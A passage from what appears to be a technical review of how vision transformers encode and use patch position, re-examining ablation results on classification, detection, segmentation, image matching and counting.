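If the activations of the selected features do not change, the hidden state is exactly the original one. Otherwise it changes only along those features' dictionary vectors.

They then swapped a patch's positional features either with those of the patch at the same place in another image or with those of a patch elsewhere in its own image. They left the pixels unchanged.

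| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Exchanged with the same place in another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Exchanged with another place in the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Positional features set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Positional features set to their average | 62.8 | 59.8 | 65.1 |
| Matched non-positional features set to zero | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

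(DINO is missing because it has no classification head.)

Taking the positional features from a different image lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points, which suggests that they don't also describe what a patch shows. Taking them from the wrong place in the same image lowers it by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more. These networks therefore rely on the position that the features encode. In one example, the exchange within the image changed the prediction from coffee pot to water jug. The intact supervised network classified 54 of the first 64 validation images correctly. It still got all 54 right after the exchange between images, but only 35 after the exchange within the image.

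The two exchanges change the hidden state by different amounts. A feature that marks a place has nearly the same activation there in every image, so exchanging its activations between images hardly alters the hidden state. That this exchange has little effect on performance does not prove that a larger change unrelated to position would also have little effect.

For the comparison in the last row of the table, Mannes and colleagues drew features that matched the positional ones in how often and how strongly they were active. A random selection would have been mostly inactive, because half of all features in the dictionary are active on less than 0.5% of tokens, while the positional features are active on 14–31%. Setting the matched features to zero caused a loss of 2 to 5 points. The loss from setting the positional features to zero was 14 to 19 points larger, so the size of the edit explains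 only a small part of it. An equally close match is hard to construct for the exchange within an image, because moving other active features between patches would scramble the picture's content.

Exchanging the features within an image does about half the damage (48–55%) of permuting the embeddings before the first block, which left these networks at 23–30% accuracy. The damage is probably smaller because blocks 0 and 1 have already worked with correct positions before the edit, and because some position information lies outside the selected features.

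### Position that remains readable

The autoencoder's error contains much of that remaining information. With the positional features set to zero, a probe at block 2 identified the exact position of 6–28% of patches when the error was left out and 57–93% when it was added back.

| Network, positional features at zero, error added back | Exact position readable (%) | SSDC | Accuracy lost (points) |
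|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 93.2 | 0.09 | 22.0 |
| Supervised | 67.2 | 0.25 | 19.6 |
| SAM | 57.0 | 0.23 | 15.8 |

A probe can still decode the exact position of nearly every patch in AugReg, yet the network's classification accuracy falls by 22 points. Position is hardest to decode in SAM, which loses the least classification accuracy. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but this order is the opposite of what we would expect if a probe's accuracy measured how much position information the classifier can still use.

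A probe probably does so well here because its training can amplify weak signals. Mannes and colleagues rescaled the numbers in each hidden state to a common spread before fitting their probes, so a faint trace of position in the error can count as much as a strong feature. The network's own weights are fixed, so they can't adapt to the edit. The experiment doesn't show whether the network uses the position information in the error. Testing that would require scrambling the error as well.

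### Switching off rotations

The same method fails on rotary networks. Passing the hidden states of one rotary ViT-Base through an autoencoder shifted SSDC by up to 0.214 before any edit. The search for positional features also found little there, with the most selective feature scoring 3.4, compared with averages of 5.2–9.8 for the selected features in networks with added embeddings.

But the rotations can be edited exactly. Each ViT-Base head has 16 planes that rotate with the patch's row and 16 that rotate with its column. Setting the angle of a plane to zero for all patches leaves its queries and keys unrotated, and one can do this for one axis, a range of blocks or a single head. With the row planes off, the attention score becomes

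$$\sqrt d\,s_{ij}=\underbrace{\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{row planes}}q_i^{(m)}\cdot k_j^{(m)}}_{\text{no rotation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{column planes}}q_i^{(m)}\cdot R_{\Delta_m}k_j^{(m)}}_{\text{rotation by column offset}} ,$$

where $q_i^{(m)}$ and $k_j^{(m)}$ are the pairs of numbers in plane $m$ and the angle $\Delta_m$ is proportional to $c_j-c_i$.

When the row planes are turned off in every block, the permutation argument applies within each column. Swapping two patches in the same column then only swaps their final vectors, so no probe can recover the row when patch contents are shuffled. At block 4, row probes in the four rotary networks fell to about 8%, close to the 7.1% expected from guessing. Column probes stayed within 7 points of their level in the intact networks, which the argument doesn't guarantee for a network trained with both sets of rotations. Removing the column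 planes had the opposite effect, and when 16 random planes were removed, neither probe fell to chance. The clean split between rows and columns therefore follows largely from the design of the encoding, whereas networks with added embeddings had to learn it in training.

### Position returns in later blocks

Rotary encoding acts in every block, so the later blocks can still supply position if the early ones have no rotations. Mannes and colleagues measured the amount of spatial structure at the input to block 11, on a scale where 0 is a network without any rotations and 1 is the intact network.

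| Blocks without rotations | Rotary ViT-Base | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The rotary ViT-Base depends more on its later blocks and DINOv3 more on its earlier ones. Blocks 6 to 10 still apply their usual rotations, which should produce some spatial structure on their own. The return of structure that Mannes and colleagues call "rebuilding" therefore need not involve a special repair mechanism.

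Accuracy also partly recovers. The three rotary classifiers score 24–39% with no rotations and 49–71% when rotations are missing only from blocks 0–5, which restores 43–69% of the lost accuracy.

Mannes and colleagues next tested which heads restore spatial structure. They kept the rotations off in blocks 0–5, also switched them off for the same head number in each of blocks 6–11, and measured how much less spatial structure returned. Each test therefore covered six heads that share no weights. In most cases, the heads with the largest effect restored mainly one axis. In the rotary ViT-Base, switching off the rotations for head 6 lowered the recovery of rows by 5.2 points and of columns by 0.1.

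They fixed the top head of each network by this measure before looking at its effect on accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy intact (%) | Rotations off in blocks 0–5 (%) | Further cost of top head | Further cost of next head | Cost of top head in intact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary ViT-Base | 84.6 | 70.5 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Rotary ViT-Base with a register | 83.9 | 56.3 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
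| Rotary ViT-Small | 81.3 | 48.7 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

(Costs are in percentage points.)

In all three networks, removing rotations lowered accuracy most in the head with the most spatial structure. If spatial structure were unrelated to the effect on accuracy, the probability of this happening in all three would be 1 in 864 (12×12×6). Unfamiliar inputs do not seem to explain the drop, because giving the head the rotations of randomly permuted positions, which were present in training, lowered accuracy by 3.5, 5.9 and 6.2 points, about as much as removing the rotations.

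The last column limits what we can conclude about ordinary images. In the intact networks, switching off the top head lowers accuracy by 1.2 points or less, and switching off one or two other heads lowers it more. The top head matters when the network has to recover from missing early rotations, which never happens in normal use. Accuracy is also only loosely related to how readable the coordinates are. In the rotary ViT-Small, switching off the top head had no clear effect on row or column probes, yet it reduced accuracy the most.

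Spatial structure can also change without much effect on classification accuracy. In the rotary ViT-Base, deleting the whole attention output of block 2, 3 or 4 lowered SSDC after block 4 by 0.08 to 0.09 but changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point.

### One network with both signals

Removing the rotations from the hybrid ViT-Base, which has both an added embedding and rotations, cut its accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though exact position became slightly easier to read (85.1% to 88.6%). Every patch still had its embedding, but that did not make up for the missing rotations.

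The embedding provides most of the early spatial structure, and the rotations provide most of the late structure. Without rotations, SSDC stays at or above 96% of its intact value through block 6, then drops to 0.23 at block 8 and 0.09 at block 11, versus 0.56 and 0.43 in the intact network. Without the embedding, SSDC is near zero until block 3 and climbs to 0.42 by block 11, and the exact position of only 4.1% of patches is readable at block 4.

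A head that learned to find the patch on the left by rotating its queries and keys cannot do so without the rotations, even if each patch's own coordinates are perfectly readable. The weights might have learned to compare coordinates from the embedding instead, but the rotations made this largely unnecessary during training. The loss of this ability to find particular patches may also explain why the probe's accuracy rose. Without rotations, attention may spread more evenly over the image and add much the same vector to every patch, which would preserve the differences between their embeddings. Mannes and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report no accuracy for the hybrid with only the embedding removed, so it is unclear how much its classifications rely on the embedding.

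### Gates between position and content

In most networks, researchers can only infer from experiments how much a layer's attention depends on position. In ConViT, they can read it from a learned gate $g$, which sets the positional share of attention in each head of the first ten layers. d'Ascoli and colleagues started all the gates at 0.73 and tracked them over 300 epochs of ImageNet training.

The average gate fell in every layer. In ConViT-Small it reached about zero in layers 6–10 (counting from 1), while some heads in layers 1–5 kept a high value. ConViT-Tiny used positional attention up to layer 4 and ConViT-Base up to layer 6. This fits the test-time results for ConViT-Tiny, where removing positional attention from the early layers caused most of the accuracy loss. But removing it from all ten layers lowered accuracy more than removing it from five, so the late gates cannot all have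 been exactly zero.

A layer with a gate near zero can still use position, because ordinary attention can use ConViT's added position embeddings, and by layer 6 a patch's hidden state already reflects its neighbours. A low gate also does not show that positional attention would be harmful in that layer. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a larger ConViT with every gate fixed at one half, it scored 82.0%, while the version with learned gates scored 82.2%. The gap was larger with a tenth of the training data, at 57.4% for fixed gates and 59.7% for learned gates.

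### Heads that look at a fixed offset

ConViT's positional attention starts out as a soft version of a convolution. Each head has a preferred offset $\Delta$, for example one patch up and one to the left. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the offset from patch $i$ to patch $j$, the initial weights are

$$a^{\text{position}}_{ij}\propto e^{-\alpha\|\delta_{ij}-\Delta\|^2} .$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how narrowly the head focuses. Away from the border, the patch at the preferred offset gets about 32% of the attention weight with $\alpha=1$ and 62% with $\alpha=2$.

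Ordinary ViTs learn heads of this kind without such a start. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) centred each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged the maps over 5,000 ImageNet images. Some heads attended to the patch itself, some to its surroundings on all sides, and some to a point directly above, below or beside it. They found the last kind, fixed-offset heads, in all 20 networks, which covered six training methods. A few of the larger networks also had heads with a diagonal offset. In networks trained with labels, captions or contrastive methods, fixed-offset heads usually occurred only in the first three to six layers, but in networks trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, they also appeared deeper.

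If a head sharply prefers the patch directly above, whatever the picture shows, its attention scores must depend on the positional signal. Content alone could hardly produce that preference, although it could make a head attend to its surroundings, since neighbouring patches often look alike. When position embeddings are added to patch embeddings, the position–position term of the attention score can produce the preference if $p_iW_Q$ matches $p_jW_K$ best when $j$ is directly above $i$.

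Walmer and colleagues suggest that fixed-offset heads are "fundamentally necessary" because a ViT has no other easy way to check whether one feature lies on a particular side of another. A head that attends equally in all directions can detect an eye near a muzzle, but not whether the eye is above or below it. The argument is plausible, but their evidence consists of attention maps. These show that training favours such heads, since every network learns them, but not that a network would fail without them.

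Other studies also found fixed attention patterns in the early layers. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) found that heads with the same pattern on every image were mostly in lower layers, while heads whose pattern depended on the content were mostly in higher ones. In an ordinary DeiT-Small, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that attention became more local in all layers during the first epochs of training. It then stayed local in the lower layers but widened again in the upper ones.

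Some training experiments show that fixed offsets are useful. In *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024), starting each head as a filter that looks at a single offset improved performance on small datasets by 3.2–7.1% over a random start. d'Ascoli and colleagues froze the attention in ConViT's first ten layers at its initial preferred offsets and trained only the rest of the network. It reached 78.6% on ImageNet, close to the 79.1% of a fully trained DeiT of similar size. When the frozen attention was random instead, the network reached 73.7%. An ImageNet classifier can therefore do well when attention in most of its layers never adapts to the image, as long as that attention is local.

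*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) tested whether a trained network relies on its local heads. It used V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads, and a task of recognising ten kinds of action in short clips. A new linear classifier was trained on the network's output after each edit, so the test measures what information survives rather than how a fixed classifier uses it. Replacing the outputs of the most spatially local quarter of heads with their average lowered accuracy by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for the quarter that ranked highest in individual importance.

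They then gave the disabled heads a fixed attention pattern. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over all pairs of patches with the same offset in space and time, and used these averages for every video. The head still collected content from other patches, but only position determined which ones. This recovered 56% of the loss for the spatially local heads, compared with 27% for the individually important ones. For the quarter of heads most local in time, it recovered 75%. So more than half of what the spatially local heads contribute on this task doesn't require content-dependent attention. But Yang and colleagues chose the heads by how far away they attend, not by whether they attend in one direction. The set can include heads that attend mainly to their own patch, so the experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of fixed-offset heads.

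## Detection, segmentation and matching between images

In the experiments so far, a network had to give one answer per image or clip, and for photographs it can often get that answer from an unordered set of patches. An object detector also has to report where each object is, which is impossible for some images without a positional signal.

Without position information, two patches with exactly the same pixels enter the network as the same vector. They have the same query and therefore the same attention weights, so attention adds the same weighted sum to both. The MLP also maps equal vectors to equal vectors, so the two stay equal through every layer. A detector that predicts a box from each final vector must then return the same box for both patches, even if they show identical buttons on opposite sides of the image.

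But few photographs contain exact duplicates, and small differences between patches can give clues to their positions. Liu and colleagues trained ViTs to recover coordinates from such clues. The argument therefore shows that a detector without position information must fail on some images, but not how often it will fail on photographs.

How the final vectors become an answer also matters. In semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class such as "road" or "sky", the software writes each patch's labels back to the place the patch came from. Two identical patches of sky correctly get the same label, and errors arise only when identical patches need different labels, like a plain white patch of wall and one of a refrigerator. Many detectors likewise return a box as an offset from the patch's own place, so the two buttons would get the same offset but still end up with two correct boxes.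 The left and right halves of a plain white plate would still cause an error, because their offsets to the plate's centre differ.

### Scores for boxes and regions

Researchers score both tasks by overlap. The intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted region $A$ and a true region $B$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If a true box covers 4×4 patches and the predicted box is the same size but one patch too far to the right, they share 12 patches and together cover 20, so the IoU is 0.6.

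For segmentation, mean IoU (mIoU) is the IoU of each class over all test images, averaged over the classes, so a rare class has as much weight as a common one. For detection, predicted boxes are sorted by confidence, and a box counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class reaches a threshold. As more boxes from the list are included, recall (the share of true objects found) rises while precision (the share of boxes that are correct) tends to fall. Average precision (AP) is the average of precision over all levels of recall. On COCO, a standard detection dataset of everyday scenes, AP is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, of which the shifted box above passes three. AP50 uses only the 0.50 threshold, so imprecise boxes can still count as correct.

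### A detector with a convolutional backbone

DETR (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) is a detector that first passes the image through ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to produce a grid with one vector for every 32×32 pixels. A transformer encoder then relates these vectors to one another. Finally, a decoder turns each of a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, into either a box or "no object".

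Identical object queries, like identical patches, would produce identical outputs, so the decoder would return the same box for every query. Carion and colleagues therefore had to keep the queries distinct, but they could remove the spatial encodings, which mark positions in the grid. The full model adds sinusoidal spatial encodings at every attention layer.

| Spatial encoding in the encoder | In the decoder | Object queries added | AP | AP50 |
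|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, every layer | Sinusoidal, every layer | every layer | 40.6 | 61.6 |
| Learned, every layer | Learned, every layer | every layer | 39.6 | 60.7 |
| None | Sinusoidal, every layer | every layer | 39.3 | 60.3 |
| Sinusoidal, at the input | Sinusoidal, at the input | at the input | 39.2 | 60.0 |
| None | None | at the input | 32.8 | 55.2 |

Carion and colleagues report that removing spatial encodings lowers AP by 7.8. But the network without them also differs from the full model in receiving its object queries only once, at the decoder's input. Compared with the network that has sinusoidal encodings and receives its queries the same way (39.2 AP), the loss is 6.4. Relative to the full model, AP falls by 19% and AP50 by only 10%, which suggests that the network still finds many of the objects but places their boxes less precisely.

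A score of 32.8 is still surprisingly high, because DETR predicts box coordinates relative to the whole image, and its decoder would return the same set of boxes for any rearrangement of the vectors in the grid. The vectors must therefore contain information about their own places, even after the experiment removed one positional signal. This information probably comes from ResNet-50, which applies many padded convolutions that spread position information inwards from the border. ResNet-50 also combines information from large areas of the image, so each vector reflects its surroundings.

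Removing the position encodings from the encoder alone lowered AP by 1.3 points, while removing the whole encoder lowered it by 3.9. The encoder therefore keeps most of its benefit without explicit position information. Carion and colleagues suggest that the encoder helps separate objects from one another. Image content may be largely sufficient for that.

### The same network on three tasks

DETR's losses are hard to compare with those of classifiers because the architectures differ. *Swin Transformer* (2021) tested the same small network on classification, detection and segmentation. Swin computes attention within windows of 7×7 patches and moves the window borders in every second layer so information can pass between windows. By default, it uses a relative position bias within each window.

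| Positional signal | ImageNet top-1 (%) | COCO box AP | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative bias | 81.3 | 50.5 | 46.1 |
| Relative bias and absolute embeddings | 81.3 | 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Absolute embeddings | 80.5 | 49.0 | 43.2 |
| None | 80.1 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| Relative bias alone, without query–key scores | 79.3 | 48.2 | 44.1 |

(ADE20K is a segmentation dataset with 150 classes.)

Without any added positional signal, the network loses 1.2 points in classification, 1.3 in detection and 2.3 in segmentation. These losses do not establish that tasks about places need position more, because the three scales are not equivalent and the ranking of the tasks depends on an arbitrary choice of how to compare them. As a share of the original score, the losses are 1.5%, 2.6% and 5.0%. Measured by how much the distance to a perfect score grows, they are 6.4%, 2.6% and 4.3%, which makes classification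 the most affected.

The kind of positional signal makes a clearer difference. Adding absolute embeddings to the relative bias leaves classification unchanged but lowers segmentation by 2.1 points. On their own, absolute embeddings improve classification by 0.4 points and slightly worsen detection and segmentation, though differences this small could be noise. *Swin Transformer* attributes the pattern to translation invariance, meaning that a network should treat an object alike wherever it appears. Image size could also explain it. COCO images have a shorter side of 480 to 800 pixels, compared with 224 for ImageNet, so absolute embeddings must be stretched over a larger grid, while the offsets within a 7×7 window stay the same.

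The network in the last row of the table uses the same attention weights for every image. It scores 44.1 in segmentation, slightly above the 43.8 of the network whose attention depends only on content. The content-based network does better by about one point in classification and detection. In this architecture, then, attention based on the distance and direction between patches works roughly as well as attention based on their contents.

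All of these networks still have some position information. A patch in Swin attends only to patches in its own window, which separates near patches from far ones. Between stages, Swin joins groups of 2×2 neighbouring patches in a fixed order, so the next layer can treat the upper left patch differently from the lower right one. The detection and segmentation heads also contain convolutions. The losses in the table therefore measure what an explicit position signal adds to these other sources.

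### Segmentation without position embeddings

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) built SegFormer without position embeddings and claimed that "positional encoding is actually not necessary for semantic segmentation". The network still gets position information from its overlapping patches and from the zero-padded 3×3 convolutions that they added to its MLPs for this purpose. Its largest version reached 51.8% mIoU on ADE20K, a record at the time.

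Xie and colleagues compared these convolutions with a positional encoding on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, at two test sizes. With the encoding, mIoU was 77.3% on 768×768 sections and 74.0% on whole 1024×2048 images. With the convolutions, it was 80.5% and 79.8%. Position embeddings need interpolation when the grid changes size, whereas a 3×3 filter works on any grid. The experiment shows that padded convolutions are a better positional signal for this network. Xie and colleagues don't report results without either signal, so their claim holds only for position encodings, not for position information in general.

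Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a plain ViT-Base from scratch on ADE20K, using 336×336 images. Without a positional signal, it labelled 64.2% of pixels correctly but reached an mIoU of only 17.4%, the lowest of the variants they compared. The two scores can differ this much because a few common classes, such as sky and wall, cover much of the image area. A patch of blue sky is easy to recognise on its own, but mIoU weights all classes equally, and the surroundings may matter more for the many rarer ones. Both scores would probably be much higher with pretraining, since ADE20K has only about 20,000 training images. The decoder is modelled on UPerNet, which contains padded convolutions. If Liu and colleagues kept them, the network had some access to position even without the positional signal.

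*Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) tested an add-on that makes attention favour nearby patches. At both model sizes, a ViT with the add-on and no position embeddings outperformed an ordinary ViT with them. This resembles the Swin result, because a preference for nearby patches is also a positional signal. The add-on also works alongside position encodings, and the paper does not propose it as a replacement for them.

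According to *What DINO saw*, absolute position leaves a trace in the patch vectors of DINO-type networks that harms segmentation of images unlike the training data. The study used these vectors for zero-shot segmentation, which groups patches without training on the new images. In a microscope image of a uniform material, for example, the same texture should get the same label everywhere, but if the vectors also encode left and right, the grouping may split the material in two. The researchers replaced the position encodings in trained networks with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between patches, and fine-tuned the networks to reproduce their original outputs. The new patch vectors were more uniform and gave better segmentations.

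### Training networks to recover lost positions

If dense tasks (those with an output for every part of an image) depend heavily on position, training a network to work out where patches belong should help with those tasks more than with classification. *DropPos* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tried this kind of training. The method hides three quarters of an image's 196 patches, then removes the position embeddings from about 37 of the remaining 49. The network has to work out where those 37 belong from their content and from the other 12, which keep their position embeddings and serve as reference points.

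Identical patches cause difficulties here too. Two patches of blue sky could be swapped without visibly changing the image, so penalising the network for confusing them teaches it little. Wang and colleagues reduce the penalty for near misses and give more weight to patches whose vectors resemble the class token. Without these changes, the network predicted positions slightly better but did worse on detection and segmentation.

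The DropPos paper compared its method with MAE, which trains a network to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches. Both methods used ViT-Base models, which were then trained further on each task.

| Pretraining | Epochs | ImageNet top-1 (%) | COCO box AP | ADE20K mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 200 | 82.2 | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| DropPos | 200 | 83.0 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| MAE | 1,600 | 83.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 |
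| DropPos | 800 | 84.2 | 47.7 | 47.8 |

After 200 epochs, DropPos leads MAE by 2.0 points in detection and 0.8 in classification. Wang and colleagues take the larger gain as a sign of better spatial reasoning. But the lead in segmentation is only 0.2 points, and in the longer runs DropPos leads by less in detection (0.4) than in classification (0.6). Detection scores are also more sensitive to pretraining in general. Between the short and long runs, MAE improves by 7.2 points in detection and 1.4 in classification. Relative to these improvements, the early gain from DropPos is larger in classification. The comparison gives no consistent evidence that DropPos helps dense tasks more than classification.

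Learning to recover positions accurately is also not enough by itself for good detection and segmentation. When Wang and colleagues hid no patches during pretraining, the network placed 99% of patches correctly in fully visible images. But it reached only 34.1 AP in detection, compared with 42.1 for the standard version, and 31.7% mIoU in segmentation, compared with 40.7%. In classification, the difference was one point. They suspect that when the whole image is visible, the network can solve the task superficially, without learning much about what the image shows.

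Wang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict patch positions with 75% of the position embeddings hidden, before and after fine-tuning the models on ImageNet class labels alone. Fine-tuning raised the probe's accuracy from 63.1% to 82.5% for MAE and from 77.3% to 88.0% for DropPos. They conclude that image classification needs a strong sense of spatial relations. But the probe measures whether positions can be decoded, not whether the classifier uses them.

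### The same pixels in two crops

Some tasks compare two images, for example to find the same point of a scene in photographs from two cameras. Position embeddings could hinder this, because the same object usually lies in different places in the two images. Shi and colleagues studied this in pretrained networks by cutting two overlapping crops from one photograph and measuring the cosine similarity between the two final vectors of each shared patch. If the second crop starts three patches further right, a dog's eye in column 8 of the first crop lies in column 5 of the second, with the same pixels but a different position embedding.

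They realigned the embeddings so that every shared patch had the same positional index in both crops, then measured again. The table gives results for crops three patches apart.

| Network | Positional signal | Similarity | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | added | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | added | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2 | added | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SigLIP2 | added | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| DINOv3 | rotary | 0.66 | 0.96 |
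| BEiT | relative bias | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from images with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and BEiT by predicting hidden patches.)

In DINOv2, the vectors of two patches with identical pixels have a similarity of only 0.53, less than the 0.61 that Shi and colleagues measured between a patch and its diagonal neighbour within one image. BEiT's perfect score means little because all its patch vectors are nearly the same, whatever the patches show.

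Similarity between the two crops could fall even in a network without any positional signal, because attention brings information from the rest of each crop into the region they share. With 14 columns and a shift of three, about a fifth of each crop lies outside the shared region, and this part differs between the two. Shi and colleagues overlook this when they argue that, since the shared region has the same pixels in both crops, any loss of similarity must come from mismatched positions.

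Realignment is the better test because it changes only positions. It closes 74% of the gap to perfect similarity in the ViT and 59% in CLIP, so mismatched embeddings cause most of the gap in these networks. It closes only 11% in DINOv2 and lowers similarity in SigLIP2, although Shi and colleagues write that realignment restores similarity in all models.

DINOv3's large improvement is puzzling because rotary encoding depends on the offsets between patches, and within the shared region these are the same in both crops even before realignment. The class token and the registers, which give rotary networks fixed reference points, may explain the improvement. It could also come from how the realignment treats patches outside the shared region. Shi and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

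A network can also learn to overcome the mismatch. VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from several images, takes its patch vectors from a DINOv2-type backbone with the usual position embeddings. It then processes all the images together in 24 further layers. When Shi and colleagues gave it the overlapping crops, the similarity of shared patches fell to its lowest point around layers 6 to 10, then rose to nearly 1 by the last layer. A probe could still read each patch's row and column almost perfectly from layer 13 onwards, so the positions must survive as small differences between otherwise similar vectors.

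### Matching stereo images

Shi and colleagues also tested pretrained networks on 370 stereo pairs, each showing one scene from two cameras placed side by side. A point in one image appears in the same row of the other, shifted sideways by a distance called the disparity, which is larger for nearer objects.

They enlarged the grid of patch vectors to 448×448 by interpolation. For each pixel $(x,y)$ of the left image, they computed the similarity $C(x,y,d)$ to the pixel $d$ steps along the same row of the right image. The estimate is an average over all possible shifts, with more weight on those of high similarity:

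$$\hat d(x,y)=\sum_d d\cdot\frac{e^{\tau C(x,y,d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\tau C(x,y,d')}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the best matches dominate. The matching error is the average distance between $\hat d$ and the true disparity, in pixels.

The positional signal was left intact, set to zero, or shuffled. The shuffle used either a separate random order for each image or the same random order for both.

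| Network | Signal | Intact | Zeroed | Shuffled separately | Same shuffle for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | added | 11.4 | 24.2 | 63.9 | 8.4 |
| DINOv2 | added | 12.6 | 38.1 | 65.3 | 9.9 |
| SigLIP2 | added | 11.0 | 39.0 | 65.7 | 8.4 |
| CLIP | added | 21.4 | 53.8 | 66.8 | 19.2 |
| Segment Anything | added | 19.7 | 47.1 | 58.1 | 9.6 |
| Data2Vec | relative bias | 17.6 | 39.6 | 62.9 | 29.0 |
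| BEiT | relative bias | 29.0 | 46.3 | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | rotary | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| MLCD | rotary | 23.3 | 38.4 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

(Segment Anything is a segmentation network.)

The patch vectors depend on the positional signal, since changing it changes the matches even when the pixels stay the same. Shi and colleagues go further and describe position embeddings as a geometric frame that anchors an image's content. On their account, matching works if both images share a frame, even a scrambled one.

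### Geometry or a shared tag

Shi and colleagues tested seven networks with added position embeddings on stereo pairs. In all seven, scrambling the grid of embeddings in the same way for both images made matching more accurate than leaving it intact. This would be surprising if the embeddings contributed knowledge of geometry, since a random order contains none. A simpler explanation is that the embeddings may just draw each match to the same place in the other image. Most disparities in the dataset they chose are smaller than a patch, so the correct match is usually the patch in the same place, which has the same position embedding.

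Suppose a patch's final vector is the sum of a content part and a position tag, which have equal length and are at right angles. The similarity of two patches is then the average of their content similarity and their tag similarity. With shuffled embeddings, the tags of different places are roughly unrelated, so a patch in another place with identical content scores $(1+0)/2=0.5$. The patch in the same place has the same tag, so it scores above 0.5 if its content is even slightly similar. With intact embeddings, neighbouring places have similar tags. If their tag similarity is 0.6, a neighbour with identical content scores $(1+0.6)/2=0.8$, and the patch in the same place scores higher only if its content similarity exceeds 0.6. Shuffling both images in the same way therefore pulls the estimated shift towards zero, which lowers the error when the true shift is small.

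The stereo pairs come from *Spring* (2023), a dataset of rendered scenes with some very close objects and many distant ones, which have small disparities. Its frames are 1,920 pixels wide. If Shi and colleagues shrank them to 448 pixels rather than cropping them, a 40-pixel disparity became about 9 pixels, less than the width of a patch.

Their other scores also fit the tag explanation. Recall@1 is the share of pixels for which the most similar position is the correct one, and recall@5 is the share for which the correct position is among the five most similar. When both images had the same shuffle, all seven networks with added embeddings had a recall@1 of 14–15% and a recall@5 of 53–56%, although their training differs greatly. If each network matched every position with the same position in the other image, recall@1 would be the share of pixels that hardly move between the images, which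 is the same for every network. The matching error would then equal the average disparity. DINO and SigLIP2 both have an error of 8.35 pixels, which may be close to that average.

Shi and colleagues do not report the error from always predicting zero disparity, which would be the natural baseline. They also do not report separate results for large disparities, where matching patches by position embedding would select the wrong patch. Another test would be to shift the right image's position embeddings by one column, which should change the disparity estimates by about one patch if those embeddings determine the match.

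Some of the increase in error without position embeddings may come from how the estimate is averaged rather than from wrong matches. When Segment Anything's embeddings were set to zero, its error rose from 19.7 to 47.1 pixels, but recall@5 stayed at 57%. DINO's error doubled, while its recall@5 fell only from 56% to 48%. Without position embeddings, patch vectors become more alike, so the weights in the average spread over the whole row. The estimate can then be far from the correct position even though that position is still among the most similar. Shuffling the embeddings separately for each image reduces recall@5 to 10–13% in these networks, because the embeddings then indicate the wrong positions.

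### The rotary exception

In the two rotary networks, giving both images the same shuffle barely changed the error. DINOv3's error was 60.4 pixels, compared with 60.5 when each image had its own shuffle, and MLCD's was 59.4 in both cases. The tag explanation accounts for part of this difference from the other networks, because rotary encoding adds no vector to the patches, so two patches in the same place have no tag to share directly.

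That does not explain why matching failed so completely. If the two images of a pair were identical, any network with the same settings for both would produce identical outputs. Every patch would match the patch in its own place perfectly, whatever the network's encoding and however badly it was scrambled. The real pairs differ mostly by shifts smaller than a patch, so much of this agreement should remain. It does in the networks with a relative position bias, which have no tags either. With the same shuffle for both images, recall@5 was 53% in Data2Vec and 51% in BEiT, close to their scores with the signal intact. In the rotary networks it was 13%, the same as with separate shuffles.

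A scrambled rotary network might be so unstable that a tiny shift in the image changes its patch vectors completely. The experiment might also have shuffled the two images differently in these networks, for instance because the code drew a new random order each time it processed an image. The near-identical scores in both networks would fit such an error. Shi and colleagues have published their code, so others could check. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that rotary networks represent position across images in a fundamentally different way.

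## Counting, spatial relations and puzzles

An unordered set of patches is often enough to recognise a dog, but it may not be enough to count the objects in a picture. Whether counting needs a positional signal depends on how the objects fall on the patch grid.

### One object or four

An image of 4×4 patches, four dark and twelve light, shows one object if the dark patches form a 2×2 square and four objects if they lie in the corners. Both arrangements contain the same 16 patches, so by the permutation argument a ViT without a positional signal must give them the same count.

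There are 1,820 ways to place four dark patches on this grid. If dark patches that share a side belong to the same object, the arrangements divide up like this:

| Number of objects | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements | 113 | 534 | 768 | 405 |

The network must give the same answer in all 1,820 cases. If they are equally common, it does best by always answering "three", which is right 42% of the time.

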